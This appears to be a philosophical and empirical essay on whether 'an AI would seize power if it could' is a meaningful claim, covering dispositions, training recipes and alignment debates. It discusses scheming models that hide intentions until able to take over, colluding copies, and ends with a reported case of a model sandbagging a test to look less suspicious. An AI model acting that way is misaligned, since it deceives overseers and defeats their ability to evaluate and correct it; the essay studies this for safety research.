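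Robert Shope had named the general mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978, in an article that Lewis cites alongside Martin's. People commit it when they explain what a thing is like now by what would happen in certain circumstances, and overlook that those circumstances would change the thing. Suppose somebody defines a dark room as one that would look dark to anyone who switched on the lamp to check. No room with a working lamp would count as dark, because checking would light the room.

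Training that adds capability can work like a fink. Suppose a checkpoint would leave a chance of power alone, partly because nothing in its weights inclines it to seek resources beyond the current task. Its developer wants it to manage year-long projects and trains it on thousands of simulated ones, in which runs that secure more money and computers early on usually get more reward. The trained model plans far better and has a strong tendency to acquire things. "If it had the skill to take over, it would" is then true of the original checkpoint, even though that checkpoint has no such tendency, just as "if a conductor touched it, it would conduct" is true of Martin's dead wire. Conversely, a checkpoint that would grab power today might lose that tendency while gaining the ability to act on it, perhaps because the same training penalised overstepping.

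*Finkish Dispositions* describes a glass whose fragility has one causal basis, but striking the glass would instantly replace that basis with another. The glass is fragile and would break, but the break would not be a manifestation of the fragility it had before the blow. Likewise, a present model might be disposed to seize power for one goal, lose that goal in training, and then seize power for another goal it acquired there. Someone who had said that the model would take over if it could would have predicted the takeover correctly despite being wrong about the model.

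The sorcerer's counterpart here might be a careful developer who watches a model closely and is ready to retrain it at the first sign of ambition. If the developer's methods work, the model would not seize power if it became able to, but only because the developer would step in. Lewis makes this point with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that makes Willie dangerous belongs to his brother. The model's safety likewise depends on its developer, so a copy of its weights in someone else's hands would not have the same protection.

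These examples show that capability training could change the disposition in question. Whether it does so in real models is a matter for experiment.

### Whose wishes would they be?

Moral philosophers have met a version of this problem in trying to say what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) reviews an article by Connie Rosati that attacks one family of theories. On these theories, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, with imagination as well as intellect. Her fully informed self acts as an ideal adviser. Rosati objected that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and acquiring all that information might change her so much that the adviser's wishes were no longer hers.

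Suppose a quiet man is wondering whether to enter politics. His ideal adviser knows what it is like to win elections, command a room and ruin a rival, and tells him to run. The adviser may say this because he has acquired a taste for these things that the quiet man lacks and may not want. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's further complaint that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, so it can't properly address what kind of person to be, since people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count among her current motives. The adviser must then consider that the quiet man would hate to become someone who enjoys ruining rivals.

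Rosati's argument concerns authority, while the takeover claim is mostly a prediction. A model's powerful descendant could harm people whether or not it speaks for the model. But people often go on to say that what a model would do with power shows what it really wants, and that inference does require the powerful version to speak for the present one. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that we must not judge someone's life by ends completely alien to their own. If training gives the powerful version ends that are alien to the present checkpoint, its conduct is poor evidence of what the checkpoint wants. Beaulieu's reply also applies here. If the present checkpoint already resists being turned into something that seeks power, then a descendant that seeks power goes against its wishes.

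### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought Martin had refuted the simple analysis, but he did not give up on conditionals. His reformed analysis requires a thing to keep the relevant part of its inner makeup while the triggering condition does its work. In slightly simplified form, x is disposed at a given time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if

- x has at that time some intrinsic property B, meaning a property that an exact duplicate of x would share;
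- if s happened to x and x kept B for long enough, then s and B together would cause r; and
- B would be everything that x's own makeup contributed to that cause.

The sorcerer's glass passes Lewis's test because it would break if something struck it and it kept its molecular structure. The sorcerer would in fact change that structure, so the glass would not break if struck. Both conditionals can be true because adding something to an "if" clause can change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with a speaker who would win a race if she were an Olympic athlete, would lose it if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, and would win again if she had the broken leg but were racing snails. Martin's dead wire fails the test, as it should, because it has no inner property that would join with the touch to produce a current. It acquires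 one only when the machine reacts.

The repair works well when a model's new power comes from outside it. Suppose a model is already a good enough hacker to use an unguarded route into a government's computers. Let s be that route, and let B be whatever in the model's weights would make it use the route. If the model found s and kept B, the two together would cause it to seize power, so it has the disposition now. This is true even if the developer would have retrained the model in time to prevent the seizure.

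Lewis requires B to be the whole inner contribution because of a case that Martin pointed out to him. A glass has one property, B, but lacks a second, B′, and only the two together would make it break. If something struck the glass, it would gain B′ at once, keep B, and break, with B as part of the cause. Without this condition, the analysis would count the unstruck glass as fragile, which seemed false to Lewis.

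A present model that lacks the skill for a takeover is like this glass. Suppose its goals, B, favour seizing power, and let B′ be the skill it lacks. Training would add B′, and B and B′ together would cause the takeover. B is then only part of what the model's makeup contributes to causing it, so on the reformed analysis the present model is not disposed to take over, however bad its goals are. This analysis, which seemed to rescue the present-system view from finks, therefore makes the takeover claim false whenever the missing power is a skill.

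A defender of the present-system view might make the weaker claim that the model is disposed to *try*. A system that would try only with at least a nine-in-ten chance of success already has the willingness, but its chance of success has to rise before it acts. If the chance rises because the world's defences get worse, the trigger is external and Lewis's analysis applies without trouble. If it rises because the system becomes more skilled, the trigger again includes a change in the system itself. We can still ask what a system with the same willingness and more skill would do, but we would then be assuming that the willingness survives the change. We would also be assuming that willingness and skill are separate properties of the weights, so that one can stay the same while the other grows.

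Holding everything fixed doesn't help either. Lewis considered saying that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while all its intrinsic properties stayed the same. He rejected this because a glass that did not bend, compress or vibrate would not break. This is less of a problem for AI models, because their weights normally stay the same while they run and only the numbers computed from them change. So one can hold the weights fixed and still let the model act. But if the missing skill has to be in the weights, holding them fixed removes the power the question is about.

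Lewis also discussed a case in which an earlier event causes both the blow and the loss of fragility. A defender of the simple analysis can answer by imagining the blow without that earlier event, leaving the past as it was. This makes sense for the wire or the glass, since someone can touch or strike it whatever happened before. Training is an earlier event of this kind, because it produces the skill and may change the goals. But we cannot imagine the skill arriving while the weights stay as they were, because the skill consists in having different weights.

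Handfield and Bird reach a related result in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. People follow the rule for addition, yet death and tiredness would stop anyone from adding two numbers so long that reading them would take a thousand years. Handfield and Bird argue that at least some of these obstacles are relatively permanent and belong to the people themselves, so people do not, in any straightforward sense, have a disposition to give the right answer there. A checkpoint's incompetence is also permanent and its own. Unlike the obstacles to addition, it is a missing skill rather than an opposing tendency, but that makes it harder, if anything, to say that the checkpoint already has the whole disposition.

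The repair does not cover outside interference that leaves the inner makeup unchanged. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) discusses Alexander Bird's example of a pile of uranium large enough for a chain reaction, with a safety device that slides in rods to absorb the neutrons whenever a reaction starts. The uranium keeps its makeup and still does not explode. Software that watches a model and blocks its harmful commands would work like the rods. Lewis had met the same difficulty with poisons and their antidotes, and he answered it by adding a condition to the stimulus, so that a poison is something disposed to kill anyone who swallows it *without its antidote*. The corresponding claim about the model is that it would seize power if it had the chance and nothing was blocking it.

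### Hájek's defence of the conditional

Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, thinks that Lewis conceded to Martin too easily. He agrees that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, but denies that it is disposed to break when struck. Instead, it is disposed to turn sturdy, a disposition that other glasses lack because the sorcerer's spells don't work on them. He thinks philosophers went wrong by treating an everyday word like "fragile" as equivalent to "disposed to break when struck". He would also add the environment to the stimulus, since a match in a kitchen is disposed to light but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not.

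Hájek's distinction explains how two people can disagree about the same model without either being mistaken. "Power-seeking" is an everyday word like "fragile" or "live", and it does not describe the checkpoint that acquires its pull towards resources only in training, just as "live" does not describe the dead wire. Hájek would say that a formula that mentions the environment, "disposed to seize power when trained until it can", does describe the checkpoint. An engineer deciding whether to deploy the checkpoint today cares mostly about whether the everyday word applies, while somebody deciding whether to train it for another year cares about the formula.

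Hájek mainly objects to the word "would". He argues that a glass with a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck is fragile, but that "if something struck it, it would break" is false, because it might survive. The same is true of a glass that breaks unless the blow lands on one small strong spot. He calls such dispositions "minkish", with the "mi" taken from "might", and thinks that nearly all ordinary dispositions are like this. In some contexts a disposition need not even be likely to show itself. People may truly say that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked, even if they attack less than half the time, because other snakes are much more docile.

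Software usually picks a language model's words partly at random, and small changes in a prompt can alter the result, so a model's dispositions will usually be minkish too. A model that seized power in nine runs out of ten would be dangerous in practice, although on Hájek's reasoning "it would seize power" is strictly false of it. He shows that weakening such a claim with "probably" also fails in the case of the strong spot. Breaking is very unlikely if the blow lands there and very likely if it lands elsewhere, so there need be no single probability of breaking until one knows where the blow would land. Similarly, a model might be almost certain to seize power after one kind of training and almost certain not to after another. Whether it would "probably" seize power then depends on how likely each kind of training is, and that depends on the developer.

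### Saying which condition is meant

A natural reply to the Caesar puzzle is to specify the supposition more fully. "If Caesar had commanded in Korea, with his own character and a modern general's education" leaves little to argue about. J. L. Mackie illustrated the difficulty with a wet match. "If you had struck that match, it would not have lit" is true if we imagine someone striking it wet, but false if we imagine the careful person who was holding it, who would have dried it first. According to Rieger (2017), *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, Mackie concluded that such sentences have conditions for being acceptable but not for being true. Robert Stalnaker, who developed an account like Lewis's, answered that a sentence may lack a definite truth value even though each proposition people use it to express has one, and that context determines which proposition is meant.

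The most charitable interpretation of the no-single-answer view, and probably the best one, is that the takeover claim is vague because it doesn't specify how the system gains power. That vagueness doesn't justify dismissing the claim. Lewis thought that a vague counterfactual is definitely true or false if it has the same truth value on every reasonable way of making it precise. If a model would seize power however it got the chance, then "it would take over if it could" is true of it, even if we don't specify how it got the chance. So the no-single-answer view rests partly on a guess that different routes to power would lead to different conduct. That guess could be wrong about a particular model.

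When the routes do differ, the flat claim that a model *wouldn't* take over is no more correct than the claim that it would. Quine had another pair of examples, which ask whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French if the two composers had been compatriots. A world where both were Italian seems no closer to ours than one where both were French. Lewis concluded that both answers are false, and Stalnaker that they are neither true nor false. Either account would treat the two claims about the model alike.

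Rieger doubts that a counterfactual can always be completed by stating what is held fixed. If "I am hungry" is unclear, one can add a name and a time, but what a speaker holds fixed in a counterfactual can be arbitrarily complicated, and sometimes the speaker has nothing particular in mind. The examples of the broken leg and the snails raise the same worry, since another detail could always reverse the answer. Rieger concludes, roughly in agreement with Quine, that counterfactuals are unsuitable for describing reality as it is independently of us.

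The worry is less serious for AI models than for Caesar. A developer can write down a training run in full, including its data, rewards, order of steps and random starting numbers, but nobody could do this for Caesar's education at a modern military academy. The description is detailed enough once adding more would not change the answer. In practice, though, a developer usually hasn't yet decided how to train a model that is a year or two away, so a person making a claim about that model today can't describe its training in full.

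### Five ways to fill in "if it had power"

Even without a complete specification, it helps to say what kind of change gives the system its power. The kinds below are ordered from the smallest change in the system to the largest, and the difficulties with each kind also apply to those after it.

| What the system gains | What stays the same | Difficulty that begins here |
|---|---|---|
| New access, such as passwords, money or obedient officials | Weights and surrounding software | Vagueness about which opportunity |
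| Tools and other scaffolding | Weights | Whose disposition it is |
| More computing time | Weights | Whether the version that has thought longer speaks for the original (Rosati) |
| Further training of the same weights | The model's history, and perhaps some goals | Finks and the conditional fallacy |
| A newly trained model | Perhaps the name and parts of the recipe | Whether "it" still refers to anything |

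With **new access**, Caesar gets the launch codes and an interpreter, but nobody teaches him anything. The problems of the sorcerer and the uranium rods can also arise here if a developer would intervene, but Lewis's repair solves the first and a longer description of the stimulus solves the second. The only difficulty left is vagueness, of the ordinary kind that also affects "fragile". If new access were enough for decisive power, the philosophical objections would not be a problem for the present-system view.

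**Tools** are to a model what a modern general staff would be to Caesar. The weights stay the same, but the model now acts together with its software, and the skill may belong to the software. *Finkish Dispositions* discusses dispositions that come in pairs. A yellow disc is disposed to cause a certain sensation in Lewis, and he is disposed to have that sensation when he sees the disc. One can ascribe the disposition to either of them or to the pair, and in simple cases the choice doesn't matter. It matters if the interaction would change one of them. A model that receives its notes from earlier work in every prompt may act on them in ways it would not without them, so a claim about the model with its tools need not hold for the model alone.

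The possibility that a tool might do most of the damage is less of a worry. Lewis retells Daniel Nolan's story of the Hater of Styrofoam, who comes running when he hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and tears it apart. The dishes end up broken, but calling them fragile would be misleading at best, because fragile things break by a more direct process. HIV kills mostly through other infections, yet people still call it a lethal virus. "Takes over" is surely more like "lethal" than like "fragile". If a model directs a program that shuts down a power grid, it won't matter to the people without electricity which of the two sent the command.

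Giving a model more **computing time** is like giving Caesar thirty years in a library before he takes command. The model can reason for longer about each decision, or run as thousands of copies that check one another's work. Its weights stay the same, so by Lewis's standard its causal bases seem to stay the same too. But each step of its reasoning depends on the text it has already produced, and after the equivalent of a year's thought it might reject a conclusion it now reaches in a minute. This raises Rosati's question, because it is hard to say whether the long deliberation reveals what the model wanted all along or gives it new wants. The weights don't settle this, since the same weights produce both the quick conclusion and the later one. We can still predict what the model would do after a year's thought, but it is harder to infer from that prediction what the model is like when it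 has only a minute.

**Further training** is like sending Caesar to a military academy, where he may pick up the academy's opinions along with its tactics. Because training gives the model power partly by changing its weights, it can act as a fink, altering the very disposition we are asking about. Judging the model's present character by its conduct afterwards therefore risks the conditional fallacy. Lewis's repair, which holds the disposition's causal basis fixed, no longer gives people the claim they want, because the model's present causal basis lacks the skill. There is no sharp point at which this difficulty starts. An hour of extra training on spreadsheets is unlikely to change a model's attitude to power, but a year of training on strategy might. We can specify the amount of training, but we need evidence about its effects to say how much of the model's character would survive.

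If the system that gains power is a newly trained model, the commander in Korea is like a child born in 1900 whom admirers named Caesar and raised on Caesar's writings. Asking what *he* would have done is then a problem, because the man in Rome and the man in Korea are different people. *Equivocation and the Paradoxes* (2001), a philosophy handout, gives Lewis's answer to a similar question, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey could have been a robot. Lewis says it depends on what one means by "could have been". In some contexts the words express a property that Humphrey has, and in others one that he lacks. A developer may likewise call a new model the next version of the old one, and for customers this may be true in every way that matters.

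But a disposition belongs to a particular thing at a particular time, and both the simple analysis and Lewis's reformed one assume this. If a developer trains a new model from random weights, the new model keeps none of the weights that could have held the old checkpoint's disposition. The claim that a checkpoint's successor would take over may still be true and very important. But it could be true even if the checkpoint itself were harmless, so its truth must depend on something else the two models share, such as the way their developer made them.

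## Third view: the claim is about a training recipe and the models it produces

Most people cannot speak Finnish, but many of them could learn. Barbara Vetter, a philosopher who explains what is possible by what particular things can do or become, calls this an iterated potentiality. *Potentiality* (Giannini and Tugby, 2020) uses Finnish to illustrate her idea, since someone may lack the potentiality to speak the language but have the potentiality to acquire it. *Potentiality and Would-Counterfactuals* (Casini, 2022) gives the example of water, which cannot break but can freeze into ice, which can. Since a potentiality is itself a property, a thing can have a potentiality to acquire another potentiality, and so on for any number of steps.

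Vetter's account of iterated potentiality looks like what the takeover claim needs. On this account, "if x were F, x could be G" is true when x has an iterated potentiality to be G and being F is an earlier stage in it. Here x is a present checkpoint, F is having the skill that a takeover requires, and G is seizing power. On Lewis's reformed analysis, the takeover claim was false because the checkpoint lacks that skill, but on Vetter's account having the skill is just an earlier stage in the potentiality to seize power.

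This result is too easy to get. Enough further training can turn almost any weights into almost any model, so nearly every checkpoint could become a powerful model that seizes control and could also become one that doesn't. A claim about what a model would do is stronger than a claim about what it could do. Vetter suggests deriving "would" by a rule of Lewis's, on which "if P, it would be that Q" means that it is not the case that if P, it might be that not Q. Casini works out the consequences of this rule. Applied to a model, it makes "it would seize power if it had the skill" true only if the model has no potentiality to gain the skill and then refrain. A single feasible training run that ends in a capable, well-behaved model makes the claim false, and a single run that ends in a capable model that seizes power makes "it would not seize power" false too. Vetter lets the context restrict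 which potentialities count, but Casini concludes that an account of "would" along these lines first needs a much better explanation of iteration.

The recipe view keeps the idea of stages but drops the all-or-nothing "would". It restates "this model would seize power if it could" as "this recipe, carried further, tends to yield models that do". If a developer ran one recipe a thousand times, each time with enough computing power to reach the dangerous level of skill, some share q of the resulting models would seize power given a real chance. On the recipe view, the takeover claim is about q. Each of the thousand models already has the skill and lacks only an opportunity, so nobody has to imagine its weights changing.

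The recipe, the developer and the developer's computers jointly have the potentiality to produce a model that seizes power, so the claim is partly about what the developer will do. The old checkpoint cannot have this tendency, because a successor trained from scratch keeps none of its weights, and a recipe does nothing on its own. Another of Vetter's notions, joint potentiality, fits better. Neither the singer Dietrich Fischer-Dieskau nor the pianist Gerald Moore could perform Schubert's *Winterreise* alone, but they had a joint potentiality to perform it together.

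This view is a poor account of what people usually mean when they point at a chatbot and say it would take over. A tendency among models trained a certain way doesn't settle what one of them would do, just as a tendency to bite in a line of dogs doesn't settle whether a particular dog will. But the view fits the decision developers face, which is whether to keep building more capable models the way they do now.

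### A series of models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the trend across a developer's successive models would give people warning of danger. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book draws too sharp a line between present AI and superintelligence. He pictures models M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last, with no clear point at which the dangerous ones begin. If developers fail to train out a tendency to act covertly for a model's own ends, that tendency may grow, shrink or stay level from one model to the next, but he expects people to see it in increasingly large failures well before any model could take over.

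Barak argues that the series would give no warning only if some model Mₙ developed covert goals, cared about nothing except taking over, identified with its successors, and lay in wait until Mₙ₊ₖ was strong enough to act. He finds that very unlikely. The book's supplement compares testing an AI to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town and then the real dictator of a country. Barak answers that there would be many Bobs in real jobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and one might run an actual town and then a province. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

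Barak claims only that developers will have many chances rather than one. He does not expect things to go well by default. He thinks that if developers fail, they will fail many times, with growing damage, and that they may explain the failures away.

Yudkowsky replied that the gap lies between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". In the book's terms, an AI before the gap can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, while an AI after it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. He argued that even a smooth transition requires generalising across the gap. However small the steps between models, every model that people have tested and survived comes before it. Barak is extrapolating from those models, and the disagreement is over whether the trend continues smoothly past the last safe one.

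A commenter on Barak's post showed how a gradual rise in an AI's chances of taking over could lead to an abrupt change in its behaviour. Suppose that the AI's estimate of its chances rises by one percentage point a day, and that it will make an attempt only when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong, and on day 23 it makes an all-out attempt. If it instead put in effort in proportion to its chances, they would see a feeble attempt on the first day and a stronger one on the tenth. The commenter thought this second policy would be insanely bad for the AI. The ambitious system described earlier, with its threshold of 0.9, behaves like the AI that waits.

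Barak answered that the example assumes the AI cares only about escaping and taking over, and that it treats the AI as a single entity. If many copies are running, and several companies have models of similar ability, some copies may get caught even if all of them calculate correctly. This second answer is good when the threshold is low, since twenty attempts that each have a one-in-four chance of success would almost surely produce some failures for people to study. It helps much less when the threshold is 99 per cent. Copies with the same weights and information will tend to reach the same estimate, so they may all wait together.

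Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conceded more to Barak than Yudkowsky did. He thought researchers could probably study AIs that consistently hide their intentions in testing, but that this could easily go poorly. In his example, every scheming model above some capability level X can lie in wait undetected, but models can take over only at a much higher level Y. The schemers are loosely allied, so a weaker one will let a stronger one act. Researchers can then catch and study only schemers below X, while their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The ones they catch may be unrepresentative, because schemers that have trouble hiding differ in important ways from those that hide well. Researchers would also miss many schemers just below X. If a new training method made the signs of scheming disappear, the developer could not tell whether it had removed the scheming or made the model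 slightly better at hiding it.

Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but he still expected useful results from studying them, one of which might be that the problems are getting worse and nobody has a good solution yet. The two therefore differ mainly about whether bad tendencies will show before models reach X. Barak's argument works if these tendencies become visible in models below X and developers then fix their causes. The cheating on hard tasks that Redwood Research has described is the kind of visible failure he predicted, and the models that got caught were evidently below X for that sort of misconduct. However, such cases teach people only about the tendencies that become visible.

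The speed of progress matters too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous but expected it to be fast. He would have been more hopeful if he had expected several scheming AIs to take over their companies' data centres and be shut down before the first AI that could win arrived, but he did not expect any.

Another commenter described a series of models in which the developer's methods work equally well on a weak model and a strong one, leaving the goals of both equally close to humanity's. Only the strong model can take over, and it does because it has found a better way to satisfy its goals, as in Arbital's fable about smiles. Barak's trend would be flat here, since the tendency is the same in both models. A recipe can therefore have a high q from the start, even if no model in the series can show it yet.

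### How alike are two runs of one recipe?

Talking about a recipe's tendency is useful only if the models it produces have a lot in common. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this for one kind of conduct, whether a model refuses a harmful request worded to get past its safety training. They took 25 recipes for the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. For each recipe they used three small models of a billion weights that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. Each of the resulting 150 models answered more than 3,000 such harmful requests 20 times each.

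Two models from the same pretraining run let through almost the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two models from separate runs of one recipe and 0.779 for two models from different recipes. So which requests a model let through depended mostly on the particular run, and knowing the recipe added little. This pattern identified a model's pretraining run among all 75 every time.

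The recipe did, however, account for about 49 per cent of the variation in how often models gave in, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the order of the safety examples. These estimates are rough (the recipe's share could be anywhere from 12 to 70 per cent), but they suggest that a recipe has something like a rate of misconduct, while the run determines where the misconduct occurs. This supports the recipe view only in part, because two runs with the same low rate may fail in different situations. That difference matters a great deal for a takeover, since there may be only one situation in which misconduct would be a catastrophe.

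Even a full record of the training choices, down to the random starting weights, specifies a range of models rather than a single one. Chang and colleagues retrained one of the models twice from identical starting weights, on the same text in the same order. Graphics chips do not always do arithmetic in exactly the same way, and the tiny differences evidently built up. The two new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained from different seeds were.

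It is less clear whether much larger models vary this much. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern at 150 million, 300 million and a billion weights, all far below the size of leading systems. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds and found that larger models become more similar again late in training, while smaller ones do not. Leading models trained with the same recipe may therefore differ less than these small ones did. But models whose next-word predictions agree on average over ordinary text could still disagree in a rare situation.

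Averages over several runs are steadier than single runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied human-like reasoning biases in language models and repeated the fine-tuning, the later training on examples of good answers, with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but the averages across seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original model that the study imitated. This fits the recipe view fairly well, since q is a figure about many runs and no single run has to resemble it.

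### Family resemblance

Full training runs of leading models are expensive, and developers rarely repeat one to see what varies. The evidence about such models therefore comes mostly from related models that share some of their data, methods or weights. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and had an AI judge label their behavior on 23 points, such as whether the model asked the user questions first and whether it stated its assumptions. They scored the similarity of each pair of models from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 over all pairs, 0.93 within the GPT-5.6 family, and 0.91 within the Qwen and Gemma families.

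The Claude models, at 0.77, were slightly less alike than models in general, and the difference between Opus and Haiku was especially large. Song and colleagues conclude that family alone does not reliably predict how a model behaves. So evidence about the takeover claim from one Claude model does not automatically apply to another just because they share a name.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar result in much more minor behaviour. It gave 105 models short prompts, including a request to name an unusual fruit, and looked for pairs that gave the same uncommon answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their nearest neighbour. About 43 would be expected by chance, allowing for how far each model tends to stray from the popular answers. Relatives do share quirks, but the closest match for the other 37 models was not a relative.

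A model can also inherit habits from another model's outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models choose and use tools, and found that Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than other Claude models did. Kimi-K2 was still closer to Claude when the comparison used GPT-5 as the reference, so a general drift towards one style does not explain the likeness. The paper attributes it to distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. However, Song and colleagues trained a model on another's records of completed tasks and found that much of its original profile stayed intact. Both results can hold if the amount of copied material matters, or if tool use is easier to copy than manners. Either way, a recipe that includes another company's outputs may bring in some of that company's model's habits, and the developer may not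 know which ones.

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger form of inheritance in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although none of the answers it was trained on mentioned animals.

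If goals could travel this way, a developer could pass a bad one from model to model through data that looked harmless on inspection. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appears with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. An untrained model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, the student named them 50.4 per cent of the time if the test began with the same standard introduction as the training, and 12.9 per cent if it had no introduction. A preference that mostly disappears without the introduction is a poor stand-in for a goal that survives from one generation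 of models to the next. Developers still have more reason to worry about the ordinary route, in which the data openly shows bad conduct and nobody removes it.

### Counting runs

Suppose that a developer has run its recipe a few times and every model has behaved well. How much does that show about q, the share of the recipe's models that would seize power? Assume for the moment that testers can always recognise such a model. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

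q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs, all clean | Upper bound on q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

If three training runs all produce good models, the recipe could still yield a bad one as often as 63 per cent of the time, since the chance of three good models in a row would then be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 per cent. After thirty good models in a row, the rate could still be about 10 per cent. Showing that fewer than one model in a hundred is bad would take about 300.

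Testing one model more thoroughly does not change these figures. If a single checkpoint behaves well in a million conversations, the same formula shows that it misbehaves in fewer than about three in a million such conversations. That is strong evidence about the checkpoint in those conditions, but n is still 1 for the recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a milder form of the same confusion in ordinary benchmark scores. On a test of 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error, which covers the luck of which questions were on the test, was 3.4 percentage points either way. Training the same model again with another seed moved the score by roughly twice as much.

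The upper bound is the worst case that the data still allow, and it need not be anyone's estimate of q. Someone who began by treating every value of q as equally likely would put the chance that the next model is bad at one in five after three clean runs, and at about 3 per cent after thirty. People who have other reasons to trust the recipe can start with a lower estimate, but they need to explain those reasons, because they don't come from the three runs.

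If a developer got its thirty runs cheaply by repeating only the last stages of training, the results for refusals suggest that it would learn less than it hoped. Two models that shared a pretraining run let through almost exactly the same requests, so thirty versions of one base model would show nearly the same pattern. They would give a better idea of the part of q that depends on the last stages. But if pretraining sometimes causes the problem, all thirty versions would have it or none would.

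The assumption that testers always recognise a bad model is the weakest part of the calculation. If they recognise one only with probability d, each run looks clean with probability 1 − qd, and the bound becomes the figure in the table divided by d. If testers miss half the bad models, thirty clean-looking runs bound q at about 19 per cent. Three runs give no bound, since 63 per cent divided by a half is more than 100 per cent. As models approach Greenblatt's level X, d falls towards zero, where no number of clean-looking runs can bound q.

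### What counts as the same recipe?

All of this assumes that the developer keeps using one recipe. If models improved mainly because developers fed more text and computing power into a fixed procedure, "this recipe, carried further" would have a plain meaning. The developer could write the procedure down, and later models would be larger products of it.

Most of the recent improvement, however, has come from changes to the recipe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing, has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

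Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that combined the publicly known model design of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public collections of training text from each year. By 2025 better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Two recipes might count as the same if they differ only in technical matters such as the learning schedule, which seem unlikely to affect a model's character. That would not cover changes to the training text, which brought the larger gain and, in the experiment on refusals, accounted for about half of the variation in how often models misbehaved.

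The later stage of training raises the same difficulty more sharply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a score for how well a raw model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later stage uses rewards to teach the model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. In these cases much of the added skill seems to have come from the stage that also shapes how a model treats people. A developer therefore cannot easily change the part of the recipe that makes models capable without also changing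 the part that makes them trustworthy. Kaplan also warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

A natural test would count two recipes as the same, for the takeover claim, if their differences don't affect q. Switching to another supplier's chips would then almost certainly leave the recipe the same, and rewarding models for acquiring resources in year-long simulated projects would probably make it a new one. The test is right as far as it goes, but nobody can apply it without already knowing what affects q. The no-single-answer view had a similar problem, since someone had to say which similarities between the imagined case and the real one matter. For recipes, people can at least investigate by changing one ingredient at a time and retraining, as Patel and Han did for capability and Chang and colleagues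 did for refusals. Such experiments on small models can test only behavior that small models are capable of, which excludes a takeover.

Every change of recipe also affects the count of runs. If a developer releases four well-behaved models in two years, but each came from a recipe that differed in a way that matters to q, the developer has one run of each of four recipes, and the next model will come from a fifth. The developer therefore can't count the four models as four runs of one recipe and use the table near its second row.

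## Does the absence of takeover attempts show what a model wants?

Nobody has caught an AI model trying to take over the world. Some people take this as a sign that the models have decent goals, and others think it shows only that the models are weak. A three-year-old who has never stolen a car may well be honest, but the lack of thefts isn't evidence of it, because she couldn't have stolen one.

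Observers can just as easily mistake unwillingness for inability. A model may deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a small case. During a test of AI research skills, the model had several submissions to choose from, all with unfairly high scores. It handed in one with a lower score to look less suspicious, and anyone who saw only that score would have underrated the model.

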